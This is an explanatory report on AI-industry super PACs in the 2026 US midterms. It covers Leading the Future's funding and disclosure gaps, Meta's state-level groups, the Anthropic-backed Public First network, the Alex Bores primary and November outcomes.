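# AI super PACs in the 2026 US elections: Leading the Future, its rivals and the fight over disclosure

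## Who pays for Leading the Future and Meta's super PACs, and what must they disclose?

AI companies, executives and investors spent tens of millions of dollars on the November 2026 US midterm elections through their own political groups. Leading the Future gets nearly all its money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. It wants one light set of federal rules for AI. The Public First network, whose best-known donor is the AI company Anthropic, wants stricter rules. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, runs separate groups that work mostly in state elections.

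The dispute is largely over whether states or the federal government should regulate AI. States have led in recent years, and much of the industry wants a federal law that overrides theirs, known as preemption. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules as part of a larger bill, with support from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI, but the Senate rejected it, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million push against tougher AI laws*. Wealthy backers of the industry's groups argue that the United States could otherwise lose the AI race to China. Their opponents call the technology a threat to jobs, children and the environment, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026).

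### What the law makes public

A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. It may take money from individuals, companies, unions and other committees, but it may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. It mostly buys advertising through independent expenditures, meaning money spent to support or oppose a candidate without coordinating with any campaign. Super PACs in federal races report their finances to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law.

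Once a committee has spent $10,000 on independent expenditures in a race, it must file one of those reports with the FEC within 48 hours. In the last 20 days before the vote, the threshold drops to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours. On 10 June 2026, American Mission (2026), Leading the Future's affiliate for Republican races, reported two payments totalling $220,616.55 to a firm in Reno, Nevada, for media and text messages about Kevin Hern, a Republican running in Oklahoma. These reports list the payee, sum, purpose and candidate, but not the donors.

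To see who funds a super PAC, readers have to wait for its regular reports, which list everyone who has given it more than $200 in the year, along with its payments and cash. In an election year, a committee on the quarterly schedule files on 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, with further reports around the general election and at the end of January. In a year without federal elections, it files only twice. For example, Andreessen Horowitz made its first gift to Leading the Future on 22 August 2025, and the committee disclosed it in a report filed on 30 January 2026, more than five months later.

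A super PAC that starts late in a campaign may not have to name its donors until after the election. Leading the Future's network added one called Building the Future in the autumn of 2026 to support candidates who favour data centres. It began running ads in mid-October and spent $2.51 million on one Republican, Darline Graham, in the South Carolina Senate race. It had raised nothing by 30 September, the latest date covered by its accounts in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). The pre-election report covered donations only up to 14 October, so later donors would first appear in the report due 30 days after the vote.

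Federal law also requires super PACs to disclose whom they pay. The watchdog group Campaign Legal Center (2026) accuses two of Leading the Future's affiliates of breaking that rule by routing payments through shell companies.

A 501(c)(4), a "social welfare" nonprofit named after a section of the tax code, may do some election work as long as that is not its primary activity, and it generally need not name its donors. According to NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, such a group can run an "issue ad" that names a candidate and judges his or her record on AI. If the ad avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", the group only has to file an annual return with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, stating how much it raised in total. If the ad uses those phrases, the group must report the spending to the FEC.

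Dark money is election or advocacy spending whose original donors are not publicly named. It can pass through a super PAC. When a nonprofit gives to a super PAC, the super PAC accurately reports the nonprofit as its donor, but the nonprofit's own donors usually remain unnamed.

### Leading the Future and the Fairshake model

Leading the Future launched on 26 August 2025. Its leaders are Zac Moffatt, a Republican consultant who was digital director of Mitt Romney's presidential campaign, and Josh Vlasto, a Democrat who worked for Senator Chuck Schumer and Governor Andrew Cuomo of New York. In a joint launch statement, they complained of "a vast force" trying to slow AI down and to build "a patchwork of regulation". They planned to begin in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio, and promised to support allies and oppose adversaries in both parties.

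The group wants a "national regulatory framework", which NOTUS calls an industry euphemism for blocking states' ability to enforce AI legislation. That description is slightly unfair, since a federal framework could in principle contain strict rules. But the group says it opposes the patchwork of state laws, and a federal law would have to override those laws to end it.

The founders took their method from Fairshake, the super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in the 2024 elections. Vlasto was also a spokesman and strategist for Fairshake, and Andreessen Horowitz was among its largest donors. Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democrat who lost her Senate primary in California, and helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of crypto. Duong, a researcher at the advocacy group Americans for Financial Reform, puts the Fairshake network's spending in that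 cycle at $131 million across 71 congressional races.

Fairshake and Leading the Future each have a parent committee that collects money and passes it to two affiliates, one for Democratic races and one for Republican ones. The affiliates then spend heavily in primaries, typically those of the party likely to win the seat. Fairshake's affiliates are Protect Progress (for Democrats) and Defend American Jobs (for Republicans). Leading the Future's are Think Big and American Mission. Duong observes that both networks often back candidates who were already likely to win, which matters when judging any win rate they advertise. He also finds that most of the crypto groups' messages had nothing to do with crypto, and that the AI groups' ads also focus on other subjects.

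Ron Conway, a Silicon Valley investor and major Democratic donor, was a founding donor to Leading the Future, which follows the same plan as Fairshake. *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025), published on the day of the launch, recalls that Conway had been furious with Fairshake a year earlier over a $12 million purchase.

### The money on file

The table below lists the outside gifts to the network that appear in FEC records. It excludes bank interest and transfers between the network's own committees.

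| Date of gift | Donor | Committee | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 August 2025 | Andreessen Horowitz | Leading the Future | $25,000,000 |
| 22 August 2025 | Perplexity | Leading the Future | $100,000 |
| 12 September 2025 | Greg Brockman | Leading the Future | $12,500,000 |
| 12 September 2025 | Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $12,500,000 |
| 21 October 2025 | Ron Conway | Think Big | $500,000 |
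| By 31 December 2025 | Lonsdale Enterprises | American Mission | $250,000 |
| 11 February 2026 | Andreessen Horowitz | Leading the Future | $25,000,000 |
| **Total** | | | **$75,850,000** |

The figures for gifts to the parent come from Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for August to December 2025 and its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for January to March 2026. NOTUS reported Lonsdale's gift, and the date of Conway's comes from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in a tracker run by the technology writer Molly White. In December 2026 that page still put the parent's receipts at $75.1 million, the total of the two filings, so the parent seems to have received no more gifts after February.

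All three of the smaller backers announced at the launch gave money, but only Perplexity, an AI search company, appears in the parent's reports, under the name "Perplex AI Inc." Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, gave to the Republican affiliate through a company of his, and Conway gave to the Democratic affiliate. Anyone who searched only the parent's reports might wrongly conclude that neither man had paid. Together the three gave $850,000, or about 1% of the total. Andreessen Horowitz gave two thirds and the Brockmans gave a third. On this record, it is generous to call the group a coalition of the AI industry, because almost all of its money came from one investment firm and one couple.

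OpenAI itself is not on the list of donors. The filings show that the money came from Brockman, the company's president, and his wife, so they don't support Duong's reference to OpenAI's "spending on Leading the Future". However, *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge*, by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Brockman and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, were involved in starting the super PAC. It adds that OpenAI has tried to distance itself from its executives' politics.

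Leading the Future buys no campaign ads in its own name. It sent $5 million to each of its two affiliates on 15 December 2025 and again on 24 February 2026, according to the *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) from Transformer, a publication that covers the politics of AI. In the second quarter it sent each affiliate another $10 million and had $31.5 million in cash left, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Each affiliate had therefore received $20 million by the end of June.

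*Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) gives the same $20 million apiece as of early November, out of about $52 million disbursed by the parent. The Think Big figure looks slightly low, because Transformer's *Think Big* (2026) page lists $24.5 million from the parent by 14 October. The extra $4.5 million fits easily within Koltai's $52 million total, so the lower figure probably omits one or two transfers from the summer or autumn.

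The parent also gave smaller sums of $3 million to American Mission Florida, a committee for state races, and $500,000 to Build American AI, the network's nonprofit. It spent about $890,000 on consultants, lawyers, a poll and other running costs up to the end of March. According to Citation Needed, the affiliates had made $37.6 million in independent expenditures across 50 races by December 2026. Think Big spent $18.7 million, American Mission $16.3 million and Building the Future the rest. The largest item was $8.2 million against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote one of the first state AI safety laws.

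### The money announced

Leading the Future gave the press much larger totals than it filed. By 26 August 2025, the committee had taken in $25.1 million, all of it on 22 August. News reports at the launch described a $100 million effort, and Moore's summary wrongly said that the group had "amassed" that sum. The other $75 million can only have been promises.

In January 2026 Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliates, including nonprofits, had raised $125 million in 2025 and held $70 million in cash. Its super PACs reported a combined $50.8 million raised and $49.6 million in cash in filings released on 30 January, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). By April the announced figure had passed $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, while the filed total was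 about $76 million.

Pledges surely explain part of the gap. Andreessen Horowitz's second $25 million reached the committee on 11 February, and the January announcement may well have counted it already. The Brockmans never gave their second $25 million. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 1 October 2026) reports that Brockman told OpenAI's staff he had no plans to give it and called the affair "so much of a distraction". If the announced totals included both sums, about $24 million of the $125 million is still missing from the public record, as is about $39 million of the $140 million.

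Pledges cannot explain the gap in cash on hand, though, because cash on hand is money already in the bank. The announced $70 million is about $20 million more than the three super PACs reported. If the announcement was accurate, the extra money was in a part of the network that doesn't file such reports with the FEC, probably Build American AI. Its parent had given it only $500,000 by then, so most of the money would have come directly from the parent's donors or from other donors. Public filings don't show which.

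An honest counting mistake probably explains why Koltai writes that FEC filings show $125 million in funding for the network. The figure matches the group's January announcement, but that is probably a coincidence. Andreessen Horowitz made two gifts of $25 million through a limited liability company. The committee reported each gift on one line under the firm's name, then attributed half of it to each of the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, on two more lines of $12.5 million. The founders' lines do not represent additional money. Adding up every line therefore counts the firm's $50 million twice and raises the total from $75 million to $125 million.

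Other published totals are wrong or differ for similar reasons. Citation Needed's combined figure of $80.8 million in December appears to count a $5 million transfer from the parent to Think Big as new money. Its July figure of $75.8 million agrees with the table above. Transformer's $75.54 million for the parent alone includes some $436,000 in bank interest. Public Citizen classes the whole $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz as corporate money, whereas NOTUS reports the first half as personal gifts from the firm's two founders. The same form supports both descriptions. The best figure for new money entering the network's super PACs is about $76 million.

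### Meta's groups in the states

Meta, by contrast, openly funds its super PACs with company money and focuses mostly on state politics, where legislators have written the AI laws that the industry dislikes. It has four groups. The American Technology Excellence Project works across several states, while Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, whose first four initials spell "Meta", works only in California. Like Leading the Future, Meta also has a group for each party. The Forge the Future Project backs Republicans and began in Texas, and Making Our Tomorrow backs Democrats and began in Illinois.

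In February 2026, reporters put Meta's planned spending at $65 million, nearly as much as Leading the Future's super PACs have reported raising in total. Public Citizen says the money is meant to oppose state lawmakers who support AI regulation. Duong also finds that Meta's groups are active mostly in state legislative races.

News reports call these groups super PACs in the everyday sense that they take very large sums from a company and spend them on elections. The FEC's reporting system covers elections for president, Senate and House, so a group that spends only on a seat in the Illinois legislature has no reason to file with the FEC. It reports under state law to an agency such as the Illinois State Board of Elections, the Texas Ethics Commission or the California Secretary of State. Each agency has its own forms and deadlines.

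The IRS is involved because these groups claim a tax exemption for political organisations under section 527 of the tax code. A 527 group outside the FEC's system must normally file Form 8872 with the IRS, listing its contributions and expenditures. ProPublica's *Forge the Future Project* page explains that a group is exempt from this requirement if it works only on state and local races and regularly files public reports with a state. IRS records may therefore include one of Meta's groups but not another that does the same work in a different state.

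Forge the Future told the IRS that it raised $2.75 million and spent $1.36 million between January and March 2026, a period that includes the Texas primary of 3 March. It had reported raising and spending nothing in 2025. An anonymous tracker, *AI PAC Independent Expenditures*, put the combined spending of Forge the Future and Making Our Tomorrow at about $1.6 million in early March, including $66,000 that Making Our Tomorrow had just added across four Illinois races. The tracker is a weak source because it is anonymous, but its figure is at least of the same order as the one in the tax filing. These amounts are small compared with $65 million, but they cover only two of the four groups early in the year, while the $65 million was planned for the whole year.

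The donor is publicly known, so none of this is dark money in the usual sense, but readers lack a complete total. Public Citizen's count of corporate election spending in 2026, which reached $517 million, leaves out Meta's $65 million because the company did not report it to the FEC. In August, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) cited a tracker's figure of $107 million raised by AI-focused committees for federal races. Adding Meta's $65 million would raise that figure by about 60%, but it would mix money that committees had received with money that Meta had said it would spend.

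To total the Meta groups' money accurately, someone would have to collect each group's reports from each state, reconcile reporting periods that do not match, and subtract transfers between the groups to avoid the double counting that occurred in tallies of Leading the Future. Some of Leading the Future's own money is just as hard to follow. FEC records list the $3 million it sent to American Mission Florida as a payment to a state committee, so readers have to check Florida's election records to learn what the money bought.

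## What did the money do in the Bores race and in the November elections?

Alex Bores, a former computer engineer, is a two-term Democratic member of the New York State Assembly. In 2026 he ran for the US House seat that Jerry Nadler was giving up in New York's 12th district, which covers upper and midtown Manhattan. The district is among the most Democratic in the country, so the winner of the Democratic primary on 23 June was almost certain to win the seat. The two AI networks spent more on that primary than on any other contest of the year.

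### Why Leading the Future chose Bores

Bores was a sponsor of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the New York legislature passed in 2025. It applies only to the largest AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Each must publish a yearly framework explaining how it assesses and reduces risks, and disclose a serious safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it. The state's attorney general can sue a company that fails to report or makes false statements. The sponsors first wanted fines of $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones, but cut them to $1 million and $3 million to match a similar California law, according to The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*. The law is aimed at "catastrophic" risks that could injure more than 50 people, such as an AI system engineering a new virus (Brown, Izaguirre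 and Riccardi, 2026, *OpenAI’s backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator*).

Leading the Future announced in November 2025 that it would target Bores, before Governor Kathy Hochul had signed the bill. She signed it in December, after pressing lawmakers to weaken the reporting requirements and the penalties. Leading the Future then supported the final law but kept opposing Bores, in large part because he had pushed for the stronger version, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026). A group that wants Congress to write one light national law has good reason to keep an advocate of strict rules out of Congress, even if it accepts the law he helped pass in New York.

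Alyssa Cass, a strategist for the Bores campaign, thought the super PAC wanted to frighten other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, had no stake in defending Bores but largely agreed. He described the super PAC's message as a warning that anyone who leads a push for AI regulation without the industry's input will become a target (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

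Shortly before the vote, Leading the Future told The New Republic that "Anthropic and its allies" had started the spending war. The dates do not support this, because the group named Bores as a target in November and Anthropic did not make its $20 million gift to the Public First network until February. Kovacevich thinks Leading the Future's founders were reacting to Anthropic's earlier support for state AI laws, but that support was not spending on election ads.

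### The attack ads and the replies

Think Big, Leading the Future's affiliate for Democratic races, ran the campaign against Bores. Some of its ads tied him to immigration enforcement through his old job at the software company Palantir. Bores replied that he had quit Palantir during Donald Trump's first term because he was concerned about its work on immigration enforcement.

Think Big had good reason to link Bores to Trump's immigration policy, which could do real damage in a Manhattan primary. Attacking the RAISE Act would have won few votes, since 84% of New Yorkers supported it in a June 2025 poll. The immigration attack was still awkward for a network whose backers included Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir.

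Leading the Future also called Bores the only candidate in the race who was bought and paid for. Its co-leader Josh Vlasto said Anthropic, its investors and the groups it funds were spending millions to send Bores to Congress. Bores's rivals took up the theme. One of them, Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family, told him he was in the middle of "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". Bores answered that the fight was "one ideology versus another", with teachers, tech workers and progressive activists on his side.

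By early June, OpenAI employees had made 21 contributions to Bores totaling $57,500, and Google employees had given him $73,800, according to Transformer. Anthropic employees had given $186,000, more than the other two groups combined.

### How much each side spent

Published spending totals for the Bores race range from under $10 million to $27 million because reporters counted on different days and included different groups. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of FEC records for The Intercept, covers only the Leading the Future and Public First networks. Rogelberg, writing for Fortune three days after the vote, counted everyone who had spent money because of AI.

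| Date of count | Source | Against Bores | For Bores | Groups counted as supporting him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early June | Transformer | $4.17 million | $5.50 million | Jobs and Democracy, You Can Push Back, Dream NYC |
| 17 June | Brown and colleagues | $7.6 million | Over $10 million | Groups partly funded by Anthropic |
| 26 June | Rogelberg | $8 million | $19 million | All "pro-safety" super PACs |
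| 29 October | Sledge | $8.16 million | $13.16 million | Public First network only |

Sources agree closely on the spending against Bores, because Think Big was the only AI group attacking him, but they differ on the spending for him. Rogelberg's total is about $6 million higher than Sledge's, and most of the difference can be traced. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, pledged about $3.5 million. His super PAC, You Can Push Back, had spent nearly $2 million of it by the day before the vote, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Dream NYC had spent $581,549 by early June. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that two Democratic operatives formed that month, added $285,000, the Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported. If Larsen spent his whole pledge, these sums come to about $4.4 million. Late spending by Dream NYC or a smaller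 group could account for the rest.

Two other figures can be misleading. Leading the Future complained before the vote that five super PACs had spent $21 million to "prop up" Bores. Sledge's total is similar, at $21.3 million, but it covers both sides. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives about $15 million for Public First alone, perhaps because that figure includes an allied group. Sledge's $13.16 million is the better figure for the network.

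Most of this money came in the final weeks. Jobs and Democracy, the Public First affiliate for Democratic races, had spent $3.01 million by early June, less than a quarter of the network's final total. Think Big spent about half of its money in those final weeks.

### Did the attack work?

Micah Lasher, another member of the State Assembly, won the primary with 39% of the vote. Bores, whom Leading the Future had tried to keep out of Congress, came second, and Schlossberg came a distant third.

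The group got little else for its $8 million. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and after winning he promised to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores. On election night he told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs the Public First network, had said a week earlier that his group was comfortable with Lasher too: "We win either way." He was right about the policy, though he also had reason to play down a possible loss because his network was spending $13 million on Bores.

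The attack may still have worked as a threat. Any legislator considering an AI bill now knows that it could bring $8 million in hostile advertising, but also that it could bring even more in support, which is the assurance Carson wanted to give. He told NOTUS that candidates should not have to fear "the Death Star" just for taking up AI policy. So far there is little sign of fear. The day after the primary, Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) described candidates pushing for AI safety rules as "far from silenced". Matt Sledge said in The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) that by the autumn, candidates in several general election races were competing to look like the stronger supporter of regulation.

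Others think the attack backfired. In *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, Piper (2026) argues that the method Leading the Future borrowed from the crypto industry depends on voters' indifference. Crypto's super PAC, Fairshake, could punish candidates without provoking anyone because few people care about crypto, but Piper argues that many are starting to care about AI, and Bores gained support after the attacks began. Jobs and Democracy made a similar claim, saying that a crowded field had narrowed to the RAISE Act's author and one of its co-sponsors. Bores said after his defeat that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

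The attack backfired financially. Larsen said he got involved because of threats to make examples of candidates, and Carson's committee exists to counter Leading the Future. Bores ended up with more than twice as much AI money behind him as against him. It is much less clear whether the attack won him votes. In a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked only 29th out of 39. Piper called the campaign against Bores a "spectacular failure" the day before the vote, which is a strong description given that he then lost.

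The AI money probably decided little. Observers expected Lasher to beat Bores, and he led in a poll in mid-May, before most of the money arrived. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, also put $10 million behind Lasher, presumably through an outside group, since federal law caps gifts to a candidate at a few thousand dollars. With Think Big's money, that made about $18 million on the side opposing Bores, compared with $19 million supporting him. Because the sums were so nearly equal, it is hard to argue that either side bought the result.

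This evidence is thin, though. AI groups had been spending on the race since it began, so even the May poll does not show how Bores would have done if they had stayed out. He might have done better without the attacks, or he might have remained a little-known assemblyman in a crowded field.

### Win rates and safe seats

Elsewhere the networks mostly avoided each other, and both had strong records. By 9 July, Leading the Future had backed 28 candidates, of whom 25 had won their primaries, two had yet to face voters and one, Jesse Jackson Jr., had lost. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost. By CNBC's count, Leading the Future had won 96% of the decided primaries in which it backed someone, and Public First had won 91%.

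Win rates like these give a cheap endorsement of a sure winner the same weight as a multimillion-dollar fight. Public First won ten of its eleven races, but it had spent about $20 million by the end of June, and roughly two thirds of that went to supporting Bores, who lost.

Kovacevich points out that AI groups usually support incumbents, who nearly always win. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, calls this the "back the winners" strategy. A super PAC spreads small sums over races its candidates would have won anyway, which rewards loyal members of Congress and improves its record. Her clearest example is the crypto super PAC Fairshake, which claimed a success rate of about 92% in 2026. It won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

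Donors can still gain influence by spending in safe seats. Sledge suggests that the goal may be "a few friends in Congress", because a handful of members can be enough to stop a bill. A safe seat can also have a fiercely contested primary, as Manhattan did, and the primary is when it costs least to influence who holds the seat for years.

The best-known statistic about the AI groups' spending is Sledge's finding that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. That figure excludes competitive primaries. The networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, and most of that went to races whose outcome was in doubt, above all the one in Manhattan. They spent just $8.5 million on the general election.

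Leading the Future accounted for $7.4 million of that $8.5 million, and 31% of its share went to competitive races, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's analysis. All of the money for competitive races backed one Republican, Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina. Public First had spent nothing on the general election until a few days before the count, and had spent $1.1 million by 26 October.

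One explanation for the networks' light spending in the autumn is public hostility to data centres. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public "despises the data center buildout". This is surely part of the reason, as Leading the Future's network reported $34 million in cash and chose to keep most of it. But neither network has given this explanation, and there is a simpler one. A network that mainly wants allies in Congress gets more for its money in the primaries for safe seats, so it might have spent lightly in the autumn even if voters had liked data centres. However, Fairshake, on which Leading the Future is modelled, did spend heavily in close general elections. According to Piper, it spent $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown's re-election in 2024.

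### The November results

Leading the Future increased its general election spending to about $10 million by the end, again mostly in safe seats. The only close race in which it spent heavily was Graham's, and she lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Stan puts the network's spending on Graham at $4.8 million, while White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, puts it at nearly $4.1 million, including a primary runoff. Even with the higher figure, contested general election races would have received only about 9% of the two networks' spending.

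The table shows how the AI groups' candidates did in the competitive races where one of the two networks spent money and White had a result by the morning after the election.

| Race | Group | What it paid for | Outcome in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future | $4.1–4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st district | Leading the Future | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in her primary | Lost |
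| Colorado 8th district | Public First | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd district | Public First | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in his primary | Lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R), in his primary | Won |

Smaller AI groups had mixed results. Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 against Buckhout in North Carolina, and Larsen's super PAC had supported Manny Rutinel, the Democrat who unseated Evans in Colorado. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group outside both networks, backed losing Republicans in the Michigan, Iowa, Maine and Kansas Senate races.

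Most of the Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost, including Public First's own candidate in Alabama. Democrats won nearly all the competitive races on White's list, whether or not AI money backed their opponents, so a bad year for Republicans explains these defeats at least as well as a revolt against AI does. Public First's description of the results as "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts" therefore gives Public First too much credit. The data centre votes are better evidence of public feeling, since voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures that night.

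White found little public admission of defeat from the industry after the vote, though OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million in the bank.

Much of the coverage combined AI and crypto spending, which gives a false picture of both. White's headline figure of $250 million includes $170 million from crypto groups. The AI groups spent about $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. She also reports that the two industries together spent $74.7 million on the losing side of competitive races, but more than $64 million of that was crypto money in one Senate race in Ohio. Crypto groups spent heavily on close general elections, while the AI networks spent little on them.

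### What voters saw

Koltai found in a study for Bellingcat, an investigative news organisation, that the two networks' ads often did not mention AI. The study covered more than 300 online video ad campaigns for and against candidates. The published examples come from Google's Ad Transparency Center, a public archive of the ads that Google carries, and from searches covering 1 January to 23 October 2026. The study therefore leaves out television, post and text messages.

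The ads mentioned Trump in whatever way suited the audience. Think Big told voters in Utah they could trust Ben McAdams, a Democrat, because he "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement. American Mission, its Republican counterpart, promoted Chris Gober in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future's donors paid for both. Public First's affiliates did the same in Texas, where Defending Our Values supported the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and Jobs and Democracy supported the Democrat Colin Allred. None of these four ads mentioned AI.

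The ads gave voters no hint of what the people paying for them wanted, and neither did the groups' "nondescript names" (NewsTimes, 2026), such as "American Mission" and "Jobs and Democracy". Each ad may still have been accurate about its candidate, since a group that wants friends in both parties will naturally support people who disagree about Trump.

Many voters would probably want to know whether an AI super PAC had helped a candidate. In a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three quarters said that knowing about such help would make them less likely to support the candidate. Guardrails Alliance, which campaigns against Leading the Future, commissioned the poll, and people often overstate how much such facts would sway them. Still, the result suggests why both networks preferred to talk about other subjects.

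A Utah voter who saw the name Think Big on the McAdams ad could have found Leading the Future among its donors in FEC records, then looked up Leading the Future and found Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans. A Texas voter who looked up Jobs and Democracy would have found Public First Action, but FEC records would not have shown who funded it, because it is a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors.

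## Who funds the groups that want stricter AI rules, and should they have to say?

Two former members of Congress, the Oklahoma Democrat Brad Carson and the Utah Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First Action in November 2025 to counter Leading the Future. By August 2026 the nonprofit had reported raising $100 million, including $40 million from Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude. Anthropic says none of its money may go to elections. If so, the $24.3 million that Public First Action has passed to its super PACs came from other donors, whom the nonprofit has not named.

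### What Public First Action wants and how it moves money

The group wants AI companies to show the public how they manage risks, and rules aimed at the most serious near-term dangers, such as AI-assisted biological weapons and cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's announcement of the first gift (2026), the group also supports export controls on AI chips and opposes preemption unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards. Carson told CNBC that under a "comprehensive federal approach", preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order". So the two networks disagree less about whether a federal law may override state laws than about how strict that law would have to be.

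Carson and Stewart meant to work in elections from the start. Carson said at the launch that they had spoken with donors from both parties about countering the other side's "unmatched election spending". They hoped to raise $50 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole*.

Three super PACs do the election work. Carson leads Jobs and Democracy, which backs Democrats, and Stewart leads Defending Our Values, which backs Republicans. The third, Public First, is bipartisan and mostly passes its money to the other two. Unlike the nonprofit, whose name differs by one word, it must disclose its donors.

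By early November, Koltai found, FEC filings showed that the nonprofit Public First Action had given $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values and $1 million to Public First. Public First had in turn sent $4 million to Jobs and Democracy and $300,000 to Defending Our Values. The $24.3 million total counts only what Public First Action gave and excludes these later transfers.

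### Anthropic's gifts

Questions about Anthropic's political donations began before the company made any. Federal law bars government contractors from contributing to parties, political committees or candidates for federal office, and the Defense Department had awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. In late 2025, after the *New York Times* reported that senior Anthropic employees were discussing ways to spend money on politics, the *Washington Examiner* described how a contractor could get around the ban by giving to a nonprofit, which could then give to a super PAC that would report only the nonprofit's name.

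Craig Holman, who works on campaign finance at Public Citizen, told the paper that earmarking money for the super PAC in this way would still be illegal, but that the FEC tends to "look the other way". Even when a contractor, the Hamilton Company, openly gave $300,000 to a super PAC in the 2020 elections, the FEC fined it only $56,000. Carson and a spokesperson for his group would not promise to refuse Anthropic's money.

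On 12 February 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving Public First Action $20 million. It described the gift as support for safeguards and public education about AI, and complained that "vast resources" had gone to groups on the other side. It did not mention any restriction on the gift. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) treated it as election money, as did most of the coverage. A week later, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported that a committee "backed by Anthropic" was spending $450,000 to help Alex Bores. Public Citizen noted that the $20 million did "not yet" appear in FEC disclosures, though a company's gift to a nonprofit would not normally appear there.

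In April, reporters at Transformer asked Anthropic whether the gift complied with the contractor ban. According to their article, *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, a spokesperson replied that Anthropic had "restricted its donation from being used to influence federal elections". Journalists had assumed for two months that the money could be used that way, and neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had disclosed the restriction.

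Transformer argues that the ambiguity helped Public First Action, because politicians and other donors thought it was a well-funded rival to Leading the Future. That seems right. Anthropic's February announcement contained nothing false, since it described the gift as support for education, but the company left a useful misunderstanding uncorrected until a reporter raised a legal problem.

On 21 July Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million, and this time it stated the terms at once. It said neither gift could be used to influence federal, state or local elections, while the April statement had covered only federal elections. A spokesman for Public First Action had by then confirmed the restriction on the first gift, but the only public evidence for it is still the word of the donor and the recipient.

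Many reports continued to repeat the older version. In June, Fortune ran the story by Brown and colleagues under a headline saying that Anthropic had spent $10 million to rescue Bores. According to Anthropic, none of its money could have paid for that effort.

### Can restricted money still help in elections?

A restricted gift can free a nonprofit's other money for elections. Suppose a nonprofit has $60 million and plans to spend $40 million of it on public education. If a company then gives it $40 million for education only, the nonprofit can use that gift for education and spend its original $40 million on elections.

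Restricted money spent on education can also raise the amount a 501(c)(4) may spend on elections. Transformer reports that the tax limit on election work is usually read as less than half of the group's spending. A group that spends $60 million could therefore put just under $30 million into elections. If it also spends $40 million of restricted money on education, the limit rises to just under $50 million.

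The amounts that Public First Action and Anthropic have announced make it possible to check how much this mattered.

| Date | Reported total raised | From Anthropic | From everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 12 February 2026 | $30 million | None | $30 million |
| 30 June 2026 | Over $80 million | $20 million | Over $60 million |
| 20 August 2026 | $100 million | $40 million | About $60 million |

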